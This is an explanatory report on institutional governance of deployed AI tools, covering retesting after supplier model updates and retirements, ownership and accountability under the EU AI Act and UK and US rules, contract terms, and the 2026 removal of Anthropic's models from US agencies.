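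Moving a tool to another host can change its answers, as the earlier cases of server faults and hardware changes showed, so a move should trigger new tests. The tool's risk tier can usually stay the same, because the move doesn't change how much harm a wrong answer could do. The same applies to most supplier updates.

| Event | Rerun the tests? | Reconsider the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model, but the tool does the same job | Yes | Only if the new model can do more |
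| The tool gains permission to make payments or change records | Yes | Yes |
| An agency starts using a public advice chatbot to help decide claims | Yes, with new cases | Yes |
| A school opens a tool for staff to pupils | Yes, with new cases | Yes |
| Ten times as many people use the tool | Only if the questions have changed | Yes |
| Staff stop checking outputs | Test the staff's checking instead | Yes |
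| An incident causes a harm nobody had expected | Yes, with the incident added | Yes |

The EU Act's transitional rules could discourage suppliers from improving their tools. A high-risk tool on the market before the new date is generally exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, though tools for public authorities must comply by a final deadline. A supplier with an old credit-scoring product might therefore delay a redesign or describe it as minor.

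Staff may stop checking a tool's outputs or find a new use for it without telling anyone. An institution can therefore set numerical triggers for reviewing the tool's risk tier, such as the number of users doubling or staff correcting fewer than 1% of outputs. A review should come before any change of tier, because a low correction rate may mean that the tool has become more accurate.

Regular reviews can find changes that no trigger covers. The Canadian government suggests reviewing an assessment more often if a system handles high volumes, operates in a fast-changing environment or is at Level III or IV. But a tool that belongs in a higher tier may be in a low one, where reviews are rare. An organization could ask staff once a year what they now use each low-tier tool for. This would take a few minutes and might have uncovered the teacher's grading.

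## Who is accountable for a deployed tool

When someone at an agency says that the data team "owns" the benefits chatbot, they may mean that the team monitors it by running tests and reading the results. They may mean that the team has the authority to stop the chatbot or have it changed. They may also mean that the team has to explain failures to a regulator, a court or the public and accept the consequences, or that it has to pay for any harm.

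These four jobs often fall to different people. Suppose the chatbot answers 5,000 questions a week and its accuracy drops from 92% to 89%, adding 150 wrong answers a week. An analyst on the data team notices at once but has no power to switch the chatbot off. Only the head of claimant services can do that, and she reads a report on the chatbot every six weeks. By the time she reads the next one, the public may have received 900 extra wrong answers. The agency's chief executive has to explain them to the legislature, and the agency compensates claimants who missed a deadline.

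A tool owner, as defined earlier, has the authority to stop the tool and answers for it inside the institution. Owners can delegate the monitoring, and the institution normally pays for harm. One workable division looks like this:

| | Monitoring | Stopping | Answering | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool owner | Decides what to check and reads the results | Can stop the tool at any time | To the institution's leaders | Rarely |
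| Business unit | Reports errors that staff notice | Can stop using the tool in its own work | To the people it serves | Often, from its budget |
| Technology staff | Run the tests and keep the logs | Can switch the tool off in an emergency | To the tool owner | No |
| Independent reviewers | Check that the monitoring is sound | Can recommend a stop | To the board | No |
| Senior executive or board | See summaries for high-risk tools | Settle disputes | To regulators, legislators and the public | Approve compensation; regulators can fine some executives personally |
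| Supplier | Monitors its model and servers | Can withdraw a model from every customer | To the deployer, and to regulators where the law requires it | If the contract or the law requires it |

The tool owner should usually come from the business unit. Technology staff can see that a chatbot's answers have changed, but they may not know whether a claimant has one month or 14 days to report a new address. But a business manager has a reason to keep a tool that saves money, so independent reviewers need a way to report to the board without going through the owner.

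### The argument for holding the deployer accountable

The usual argument for making the bank, school or agency answer for a tool has three premises:

1. The deployer chose the use.
2. Whoever chooses a use answers for its effects.
3. Nobody can properly answer for a tool without being able to see how it performs and to stop it.

The conclusion is that the deployer is accountable and must keep the means to monitor and stop its tools.

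The deployer has usually chosen how an AI tool is used. For example, the agency, not the model company, decides to let a model advise people about housing benefit. The deployer has less clearly made a choice when a supplier adds an AI summary feature to office software and turns it on by default. In that case, an agency has chosen to use the feature only if it knows about it and leaves it on. A school also has very little choice if its district requires a particular tool.

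The idea that choosing a use brings responsibility for its effects is familiar from other kinds of outsourcing. If a bank hires a debt collector who harasses customers, the bank is still responsible to its regulator, even though the collector is a separate company. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) describes the FCA as taking the same view of AI, with firms remaining accountable even for complex models that other companies supply. A supplier that knew about a fault and concealed it should be accountable for that, along with the deployer.

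The premise that accountability depends on being able to see a problem and stop it can support two different conclusions. If a school can't tell whether its grading tool has got worse, one could conclude that the school shouldn't be held accountable for the tool, or that it shouldn't be using the tool.

### If only the supplier can see a change

Suppliers sometimes change a model without telling anyone, so a deployer may be accountable for a change it could not have known about. The FCA discussed technology risks with about 140 financial firms during 2025, and MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that firms find it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fit their own risk frameworks. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), some UK firms have held back from using outside companies' tools because it is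 unclear who is responsible when those tools make automated decisions.

HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some also consider it unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand. The FCA responds that it is reasonable to expect managers to have some understanding of these systems.

The objection is partly wrong about the facts, because a deployer can often see the effects of a model change even if it can't see the change itself. An agency that reruns its 400 test questions can find that answers about deadlines have got worse and switch the chatbot off before it knows why. But a small school district with 100 marked essays would miss most three-point drops in accuracy, as calculated earlier, so the objection is a serious one for such a district.

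One approach is to divide the duties between the supplier and the deployer. The supplier announces changes and tests the model in general, while the deployer tests it on its own cases. This gives each task to the organisation best placed to do it, but it can leave gaps. For example, a product company may assume that schools will notice marking errors, while the schools assume that the company tested the update.

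Another reply is that the deployer has a duty to obtain evidence. Before it buys a tool and after every update, it should ask which model is running, what has changed and how the new version performed in tests. A large bank can insist on answers, but a single school probably can't, and any evidence the school gets will come from a company that wants to keep the contract. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the UK regulator is concerned about firms depending too heavily on these companies.

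The strictest rule would bar institutions from using tools they can't check. Institutions would again control the tools they answer for, but they could lose useful ones. If an unchecked translation tool helps a school talk to parents who would otherwise get no translation, banning it may do more harm than its errors do.

The strict rule makes most sense for the highest-risk uses. An agency that can't check a model shouldn't let it stop people's benefits, even when the supplier is unwilling to disclose much. For less serious uses, notice from the supplier and a few local tests may be enough. Suppliers still need duties of their own in every case, because a deployer can't report a change that only the supplier knows about.

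### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act splits monitoring between the deployer and the "provider". The provider is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In a chain of companies, the provider is usually the product company. These monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems and begin in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

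*Article 26* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers to monitor a system according to its instructions for use. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may create a serious enough risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months.

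The provider must monitor the system throughout its lifetime. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to follow a written plan and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

Suppose teachers notice that their school's high-risk essay grader has started giving low marks to pupils who write in short sentences. The school would tell the product company, which would look for the same problem at other schools. If the marks could seriously harm pupils' chances, the school would have to stop using the grader in the meantime.

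This monitoring system depends on information that deployers may never send. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider "where relevant". A school that never compares the tool's marks with teachers' marks will have nothing to report. Deployers also base their monitoring on the provider's instructions, so vague instructions lead to weak monitoring.

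The AI Act treats banks differently from other deployers. If EU financial law regulates a bank's internal governance, complying with those rules counts as meeting the Act's monitoring duty for deployers. The checks on a credit model may therefore depend more on the bank's supervisor than on the Act.

Neither article requires a single named tool owner. A school could authorise one teacher to override marks and assign another to read the logs without making anyone responsible for deciding whether to keep the grader. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart is not enough to show oversight. It recommends evidence such as the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, when they must step in and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Who compensates a pupil who lost a university place because of a wrong mark depends on other laws and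 on the contracts.

### Senior managers in UK finance

UK financial regulators can act against individuals as well as firms. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that person's area, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach.

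The regime has no dedicated role for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects many firms to look to the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology, and the chief risk officer, who oversees risk controls, to take responsibility for it. But it doubts that a manager in charge of lending or complaints could avoid responsibility by pointing to either officer. Several managers may therefore be accountable for one tool, each for its effects in their own area.

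The hardest question is what counts as reasonable steps. Addleshaw Goddard describes a hypothetical manager who approves a tool after a successful pilot, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average decision time from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but the tool fails badly in the other 5%. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable for approving the tool, but calls the matter arguable.

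Monitoring could change how accountable a manager is for the harm done by a tool they approved. Suppose a tool is due to handle 10,000 customers' cases, and a review of the first 800 finds 40 serious failures. If that 5% rate continued, the tool would seriously harm 500 customers in total. A manager who pauses the tool after the review has a good defence, much better than that of a manager who lets it handle the other 9,200 cases, although both made the same decision to approve it.

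The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, looked at how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports that no respondents wanted to change the existing regime's model of accountability. According to the review, the regime is robust while AI assists people or makes recommendations. The review expects problems when AI prepares actions for a person to approve, or acts while a person only watches. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that opaque systems and model drift could then open an accountability gap. The review recommends clearer guidance on reasonable steps but no new senior management role.

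In January, a committee of MPs asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on what it expects of senior managers. On 19 October, the regulator published examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability among their main subjects. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, argues that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). In November, the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their obligations when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The reminder confirms who is accountable but doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

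Regulators have also rarely punished individuals under these rules. JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* describes the PRA's £118,808 fine for the former head of Wyelands Bank as only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaching the conduct rules since 2016. That case wasn't about AI, and the count is some years old, but managers still have few precedents for what counts as reasonable steps with an AI tool.

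### Chief AI officers in US agencies

M-25-21 gives the chief AI officer of a US federal agency the final say on which listed uses are exempt from the high-impact label and on waivers of the required safeguards.

The memorandum makes clear who decides on waivers, but not who monitors each tool. An officer in a department with 200 AI uses can't read the results for all of them, and depends on program staff to report problems. The memorandum also gives chief AI officers the job of promoting AI use, so the person who decides on waivers has a reason to grant them. The paperwork required for each waiver makes it harder to grant one carelessly. People harmed by a high-impact decision get no new right to compensation under the memorandum.

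### A person who approves each output

Many institutions rely on a "human in the loop", an employee who approves each output before it takes effect. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consider this an inadequate way to manage generative AI and think it is more important to retain overall accountability. In their view, institutions should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before they used AI. In February, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) had reported a similar concern from companies, that existing controls were under strain as AI moved into firms' main processes.

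An individual approver sees too few cases to notice a rise in a tool's error rate. Suppose 50 officers each approve 30 benefit decisions a day, and the tool's error rate rises from 2% to 4%. Each officer would go from seeing about three errors a week to six, which could easily be chance. Across the office, errors would rise from 30 to 60 a day. Someone who monitors all 1,500 daily decisions could spot the increase within days.

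Approvers also tend to accept wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced readers gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Staff who accept a tool's wrong outputs may be deferring to advice in general. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. If people defer to both, replacing the tool with a human adviser wouldn't solve the problem. These experiments don't show how often a particular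 bank's or agency's staff accept wrong outputs, so an institution has to measure that itself, for instance by planting known errors.

Approval works best when a mistake is visible in a single case and hard to undo, such as a large payment to an unfamiliar account. The approver needs enough time and the power to refuse. An officer who has to approve 200 files in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which may not be enough to open the documents behind a summary. Kirk and colleagues advise UK firms to document what the approver is expected to do, when they can intervene and how problems reach someone more senior.

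Approvers can usually reject individual outputs but can't stop the tool. If an officer rejects ten bad recommendations in a morning and misses the eleventh, it would be unfair to hold the officer solely responsible. The tool owner could have stopped the tool after the first few if someone had reported the rejections.

### The sponsor of a pilot leaves

Suppose a manager at a benefits agency pilots a tool that summarises medical evidence. She arranges the contract, receives the weekly test results and then moves to another department. Caseworkers keep using the tool, the contract renews automatically, and the results go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

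When a tool's owner leaves or changes jobs and nobody takes over, the agency still has to answer for the tool and may have to pay for its mistakes, but nobody is monitoring it or knows who may stop it. This can happen often. If an agency has 60 tools, each with a different owner, and 15% of owners leave or change jobs each year, about 9 tools will lose their owner in the first year and about 17 within two years.

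An agency could record each tool's owner in its AI inventory and check the list whenever someone changes jobs. If nobody takes over, the head of the business unit could automatically become the owner, with 30 days to keep the tool, reassign it or shut it down. The agency could set an end date for a pilot, after which access stops unless a named person accepts the tool in writing. Shutting off a tool without warning could delay claims, so staff would need notice and another way to do the work.

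Besides access to the tool, the new owner needs the baseline, test cases, alert thresholds and past incidents to tell whether the summaries have got worse since the pilot. She also needs to know what her predecessor promised the caseworkers, who may believe that someone still checks a sample of summaries every week.

### A product company resells another firm's model

Suppose a company in the EU buys a finished essay grader from a small developer and sells it to schools under its own name. Article 25 of the AI Act, reproduced in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes that company the provider if the grader is a high-risk system already on the market. The company must then monitor the grader after sale. A company that substantially modifies such a tool can also become its provider.

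The developer is no longer the provider of that grader, but it must still share technical documentation, tell the product company about known limitations and failures, and give it access for testing. The two companies can divide the work differently by contract, so a school should ask which of them investigates a wrong mark.

If the product company builds its own grader on a general-purpose model, it is the provider from the start. It must have a written agreement with the model company that sets out the information and technical access it needs to comply. A school that buys the grader isn't a party to that agreement. If the model company changes the model and marks fall, the school can stop using the grader and the product company can withdraw it, but only the model company can restore the old model.

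Under an exception in the Act, a company that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one doesn't have to cooperate with anyone who changes it anyway. A product company that turned a general writing assistant into an essay grader against such terms would take on all the duties of a provider, possibly without the documents it needs to carry them out.

### Two departments share one assistant

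Suppose a bank's customer service and lending departments share an AI assistant. Customer service asks the technology staff to shorten its answers. The answers customer service gets improve, but the ones lending staff get start to leave out exceptions to the bank's rules.

| | Questions a week | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 9,000 | 8,100 (90%) | 8,280 (92%) |
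| Lending | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 800 (80%) |
| Both | 10,000 | 9,020 (90.2%) | 9,080 (90.8%) |

Someone who monitored only overall accuracy would approve the change, even though the lending department would get 120 more wrong answers a week. Each one could affect a loan decision.

When two departments of a bank share an assistant, the bank could appoint one owner for the parts they share, such as the model, the instructions and the documents. Making both department heads joint owners might not help, since each could assume the other was monitoring the assistant. Each department would also name someone who answers for how its staff use the assistant and can suspend that use. The owner of the shared parts would release a change only if it passed both departments' tests. If the departments couldn't agree, a senior executive would decide, or the bank could give each department its own instructions.

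## Handling a supplier's model updates

When a model company replaces or withdraws a model, the deployer has to decide whether and when to move its tool to the new version. If nobody decides, the tool may stop working or switch to a model the deployer hasn't tested.

### From notice to release

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier examples runs its chatbot on Sonnet 4.5. It might use the two months like this:

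| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September | The tool owner receives the notice |
| 5 October | Technology staff connect a test copy of the chatbot to Sonnet 5.5 |
| 7 October | They run the harness on both versions |
| 12 October | Staff read every answer that changed and edit the chatbot's instructions |
| 19 October | They run the harness again |
| 22 October | The tool owner approves the new version |
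| 26 October | 5% of users get the new version |
| 2 November | 25% of users get it |
| 9 November | Everyone gets it |
| 30 November | Anthropic retires Sonnet 4.5 |

The agency tests the old version again because its guidance pages may have changed since the March baseline. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, accuracy falls from 92% to 89% in the first run, and eight of the 26 newly wrong answers concern the same deadline. Staff add an instruction about that deadline. In the second run, the new version gets 372 of the 400 everyday questions right (93%) and all 30 serious cases. But staff wrote the instruction after seeing those questions, so the agency should also test the new version on 100 questions it has held back.

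The comparison should cover the format and length of outputs as well as their accuracy. According to baeke.info's (2026) summary of Microsoft's migration advice, a replacement model can drop data fields or make summaries longer without the software reporting any errors. If a caseworker's screen takes the claimant's deadline from a dropped field, the deadline may be blank.

The agency may have to change its software too. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from the latest version of its interface, and requests that include the setting now fail. Testers who used to lower the temperature to reduce randomness have to rely on repeated runs instead.

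At 5,000 questions a week, the 5% stage produces about 250 answers, few enough for staff to grade them all. If 90% are accurate, the margin of error is 3.7 percentage points, so this stage can reveal a serious fault but not a small decline. The owner should decide beforehand what result would send everyone back to the old version.

The record of the update should include both model versions, the instructions, the test results, any known faults, and who approved the release and why. The agency can restore the old version only until 30 November, so releasing the new version on 29 November would have left one day to reverse the decision. After 30 November, the agency needs another model that it has already tested, or enough staff to answer the questions.

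An agency that buys a finished chatbot can't do most of this alone. The product company controls which model the chatbot uses, so the agency has to ask for a test account before the company changes the model.

### Version pinning and its limits

Deployers specify a model by name in their software. A dated name such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" refers to one version, while a general name may refer to whichever version the supplier currently prefers. Version pinning means using the dated name until the deployer chooses to change versions. Google Cloud also offers "auto-updated aliases", which switch to the latest stable version automatically.

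Microsoft says customers who use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud can choose one of three update settings. The tool can switch to a new version when Microsoft makes it the default, switch only when Microsoft retires the old version, or never switch automatically, in which case it stops working when the old version is retired. An untested model may be better than no service for a chatbot that gives opening hours, but stopping is probably safer for a tool that helps decide benefit claims, provided staff can take over.

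An automatic upgrade can also move a tool to a model that the deployer could not test beforehand under the same conditions. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on Azure on 31 March 2026, it moved customers on its "Standard" regional service to GPT-5.1, which had not been available on that service until then. A bank that had to keep customers' data in one region could have tried GPT-5.1 on Microsoft's global service, but only with invented data.

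The earlier cases showed that even a pinned tool's answers can change. Customers may also misread what a notice covers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer who had pinned a dated version of GPT-5 mini asked whether the model's undated name would keep working after that version shut down. OpenAI lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

### Whether an annual review can keep up

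Model companies give very different amounts of notice. The Microsoft and Google entries below reflect their terms in May 2026.

| Company | Notice before retirement | Limits on testing and use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes two weeks for previews | Safety or compliance concerns can shorten the notice |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's own Claude service set their own dates |
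| Microsoft | Sets the date at launch, usually 18 months ahead, and emails customers at least 60 days before | Customers can test the replacement for about 90 days, and Microsoft grants no extensions |
| Google Cloud | Announces the date after releasing the next stable version, with no stated minimum | New customers lose access a month before retirement |

US agencies on Microsoft's government cloud have less time to test a replacement model. Microsoft makes it available there only about 30 days before retiring the old one, although agencies can test it earlier on the commercial cloud if their data rules allow.

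Suppose a bank validates its language-model tools every January. In January 2026, it could have approved any of these models, bought directly from OpenAI or Anthropic:

| Model | Notice | Retirement | Would it last until the January 2027 review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | No |
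| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | Only if the bank finishes by 14 January |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | Only if the bank finishes by 22 January |

Some models last longer, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025 and was still active in early December 2026. But a bank that tested models only in January would probably have had to switch to an untested replacement or go without a tool for weeks. The bank can still use an annual review to decide questions such as whether a tool is worth keeping, as long as it can also complete an update within 60 days of a notice.

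OpenAI announced GPT-4.1's retirement with half the notice it promises for generally available models, and its retirement page gives no reason. Suppliers also sometimes postpone a retirement, but an institution can't plan on that. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that in September 2026 Google postponed one image model's retirement from October 2026 to March 2027.

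A model's retirement date can also depend on which company hosts it. GOV.UK Chat's transparency record lists the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired on its own platform in June 2026. The Government Digital Service gets the model through Amazon, so a different retirement date may have applied.

Institutions should check a model's retirement date before they validate the model. In *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a customer who was about to launch a project describes returning to it after a break and finding that Google would withdraw the chosen model in two months.

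Frequent updates take up a lot of reviewers' time. If 20 of an agency's 60 tools run on language models that each last 14 months, the agency will have to move a tool to a new model about 17 times a year. At 40 hours each, these moves take 680 of its 3,000 review hours. The agency can reduce that time by having several tools share a model, but then one bad update affects all of them.

It also helps to keep test cases outside the supplier's products. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for Evals, its testing tool, and told customers to move to another tool. An agency that had built its test harness in Evals would have had to replace it just as it needed to test successors to GPT-5 and GPT-4.1.

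### Waiting or moving early

An old model may have security weaknesses that its successor fixes, and its general knowledge gets more out of date each month. If it makes more errors than the new one, delaying the switch harms users. But switching takes staff time and may introduce new errors, and people who are used to the old model have to learn how the new one behaves.

Suppose the chatbot answers 5,000 questions a week, and testing a new version takes four weeks. If the new version is one percentage point more accurate, the delay causes 200 extra wrong answers. But if the agency skips the tests and the new version is three points worse, the chatbot will give 900 extra wrong answers before the owner reads the next report, as in the earlier example. Skipping the tests is better on average only if the chance of a worse version is below 18% (200 out of 1,100).

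The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. An agency should hold back a new version that makes fewer errors overall but tells people facing eviction the wrong deadline. If the old version is leaking claimants' personal data, the agency should switch it off at once, even without a tested replacement.

An agency that waits until the last week to switch models usually keeps the old model's errors for as long as possible, then has to accept whatever problems the new one brings. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early if the model has security or compliance problems. A deployer that has already tested a second model can respond much faster to an early retirement.

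### Contract terms

A contract can give the deployer the time and access it needs for this work. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, sets terms for US federal agencies. It applies to solicitations from 30 September 2025 onward and to contracts that agencies extend after that date.

| Term | What a deployer should ask for | What M-25-22 asks of agencies |
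|---|---|---|
| Notice of material change | A fixed number of days before any change to the model, settings, instructions, filters or host | Consider requiring notice of new AI features and components |
| Testing rights | A test copy of the new version, and the old version until testing ends | Must have access and time for independent evaluation |
| Logs | The date, question, answer and exact model version, in a form the deployer can export | No specific term on logs |
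| Performance guarantee | A minimum score on the deployer's own cases, and a return to the old version if the new one fails | Encouraged to require this before a new version or as a condition for keeping it |
| Exit | The deployer's data and instructions in a reusable form, and help with moving | Must include protection against lock-in, such as data and model portability |

Most of the contract terms that matter during an update are therefore optional. Contracts must let agencies monitor and evaluate a tool regularly, for example every quarter, but they can still allow the supplier to replace the model the day after a quarterly test. The Office of Management and Budget memorandum also excludes national security systems and common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, so it may not cover an AI feature added to an agency's existing office software.

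M-25-22 is stricter about test data. When an agency evaluates a tool independently, it must use data it has defined. The memorandum recommends that the vendor have no access to this data and that the data be as similar as possible to the data in real use. The agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce where practicable.

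The contract needs to define "material change". If the term means only a new product version, a supplier could change the model's default amount of reasoning without telling anyone. If it covers every server repair, the deployer will get so many notices that staff stop reading them. A list of changes that require notice is easier to enforce than a phrase such as "significant effect on performance".

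A performance guarantee also has to allow for chance. A tool that is exactly 90% accurate in the long run will score below 90% on a random set of 400 questions nearly half the time. The contract could require 90% but allow a second test on new questions before any penalty applies.

Product companies can't pass on more notice than they receive. If a model company gives 60 days' notice and the product company spends 30 of them on its own tests, a school gets at most 30. A single school has little power to negotiate, so a district or a group of districts is more likely to get these terms.

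### When an update makes a new system in law

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after a system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. That assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

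A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. Under Article 25, a deployer or other company that makes such a change becomes the provider if the system remains high-risk.

For an essay grader, the result depends on who changes what:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The product company installs a new model under an update plan that it included in its original assessment | Not a substantial modification |
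| The product company makes an unplanned switch, and the grader no longer meets the accuracy it declared | The product company must assess the grader again |
| A school chooses between two models that the product company has assessed | The school remains a deployer |
| A school connects an unassessed model, which makes the grader less accurate or less secure | The school may become the provider |

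The hardest case is when a model company changes its model without telling the product company. The product company is still the provider of the grader, even though it may not know about the change. The model company could argue that it changed only a component of the grader. The written agreement that Article 25 requires between them should specify who gives notice of changes and who tests them.

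A deployer should run its tests after every supplier update, whether or not the law counts the change as substantial. An update can change many answers without making a new system, and even an update within the original plan can introduce an error that harms someone.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical-device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them, what results they must achieve, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress put this approach into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

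This would also work well for scoring models that a bank builds itself. For example, independent reviewers could approve a plan to recalibrate a credit model every quarter with the same inputs, as long as its predictions stay within an agreed distance of actual defaults and its approval ratio between groups doesn't fall. Adding a new input, such as phone data, would need a separate review.

This approach fits language-model tools less well because an agency doesn't plan the changes itself, as a device maker does, and can't describe what a model company will do next year. The agency can still approve the tests in advance. Its plan might let the tool owner accept any model that passes them, provided the tool does the same job for the same people and gains no new permissions. Any other change would go to independent review.

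The plan needs a limit on gradual decline. If it allows each update to be one percentage point less accurate than the previous version, accuracy could fall from 92% to 87% over five updates without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original baseline as well would prevent this.

Similarly, the EU Act doesn't treat a change as a substantial modification if the provider planned and assessed it from the start. Unlike medical devices, most tools in banks, schools and agencies don't need a regulator's approval before use. If the tool owner writes the plan, chooses the pass mark and grades the results, approving changes in advance adds little protection.

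### The removal of Anthropic's models from US agencies

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that most agencies had to stop at once and the Pentagon had six months, but FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes a six-month period for agencies generally. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In March, the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

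In the 2025 federal AI inventory, which lists 3,611 uses, Claude appears 25 times, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. That is probably an undercount, because agencies don't always name the model beneath a product and the inventory excludes the Pentagon. FedScoop reported what several agencies did:

| Agency | Use of Claude | Response |
|---|---|---|
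| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | Moved to OpenAI and Google tools |
| State Department | StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users | Changed the model |
| NASA | Two chatbots, one in a pilot and one planned | Began reviewing its AI tools |
| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries, drafting and decision support, at an early stage | Stopped shortly after the announcement |
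| Health and Human Services | Department-wide access | Disabled access and told divisions to identify alternatives |

The State Department moved StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), the chatbot's data then ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025. A diplomat who asked about an election held between those dates might have got a worse answer, unless StateChat retrieved newer documents.

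Neither outlet reports any testing of StateChat before or after the switch. The department may have tested it privately, but it had only days to do so. A source told FedScoop that the order validated the department's decision to build StateChat on several models. That design made a quick switch possible, but it doesn't show that the answers were as good after the switch.

The department would have faced another update soon anyway. Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platform, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. If StateChat still uses GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, it will need a third model within a year.

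Replacing Claude was harder at the Pentagon. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), one contractor said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, and the outlet reported that recertifying systems could take months. Users quoted in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* (2026) expected the transition to take much longer than the 180 days allowed. TaxHeal's *Pentagon Tests OpenAI and Google Models to Replace Anthropic’s Claude* describes a comparative test that gave identical prompts to 25 "super users". But TaxHeal is a secondary source and gives no results, so this is weak evidence that the replacements performed as well as Claude.

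Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with different results. On 27 August, a federal judge in California permanently barred the administration from enforcing rules meant to cut the company off from the federal government, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law.

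The appeals court's reasoning relied partly on model updates. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Pinning a version would therefore only have postponed the Pentagon's concern. The dissenting judge thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions on use.

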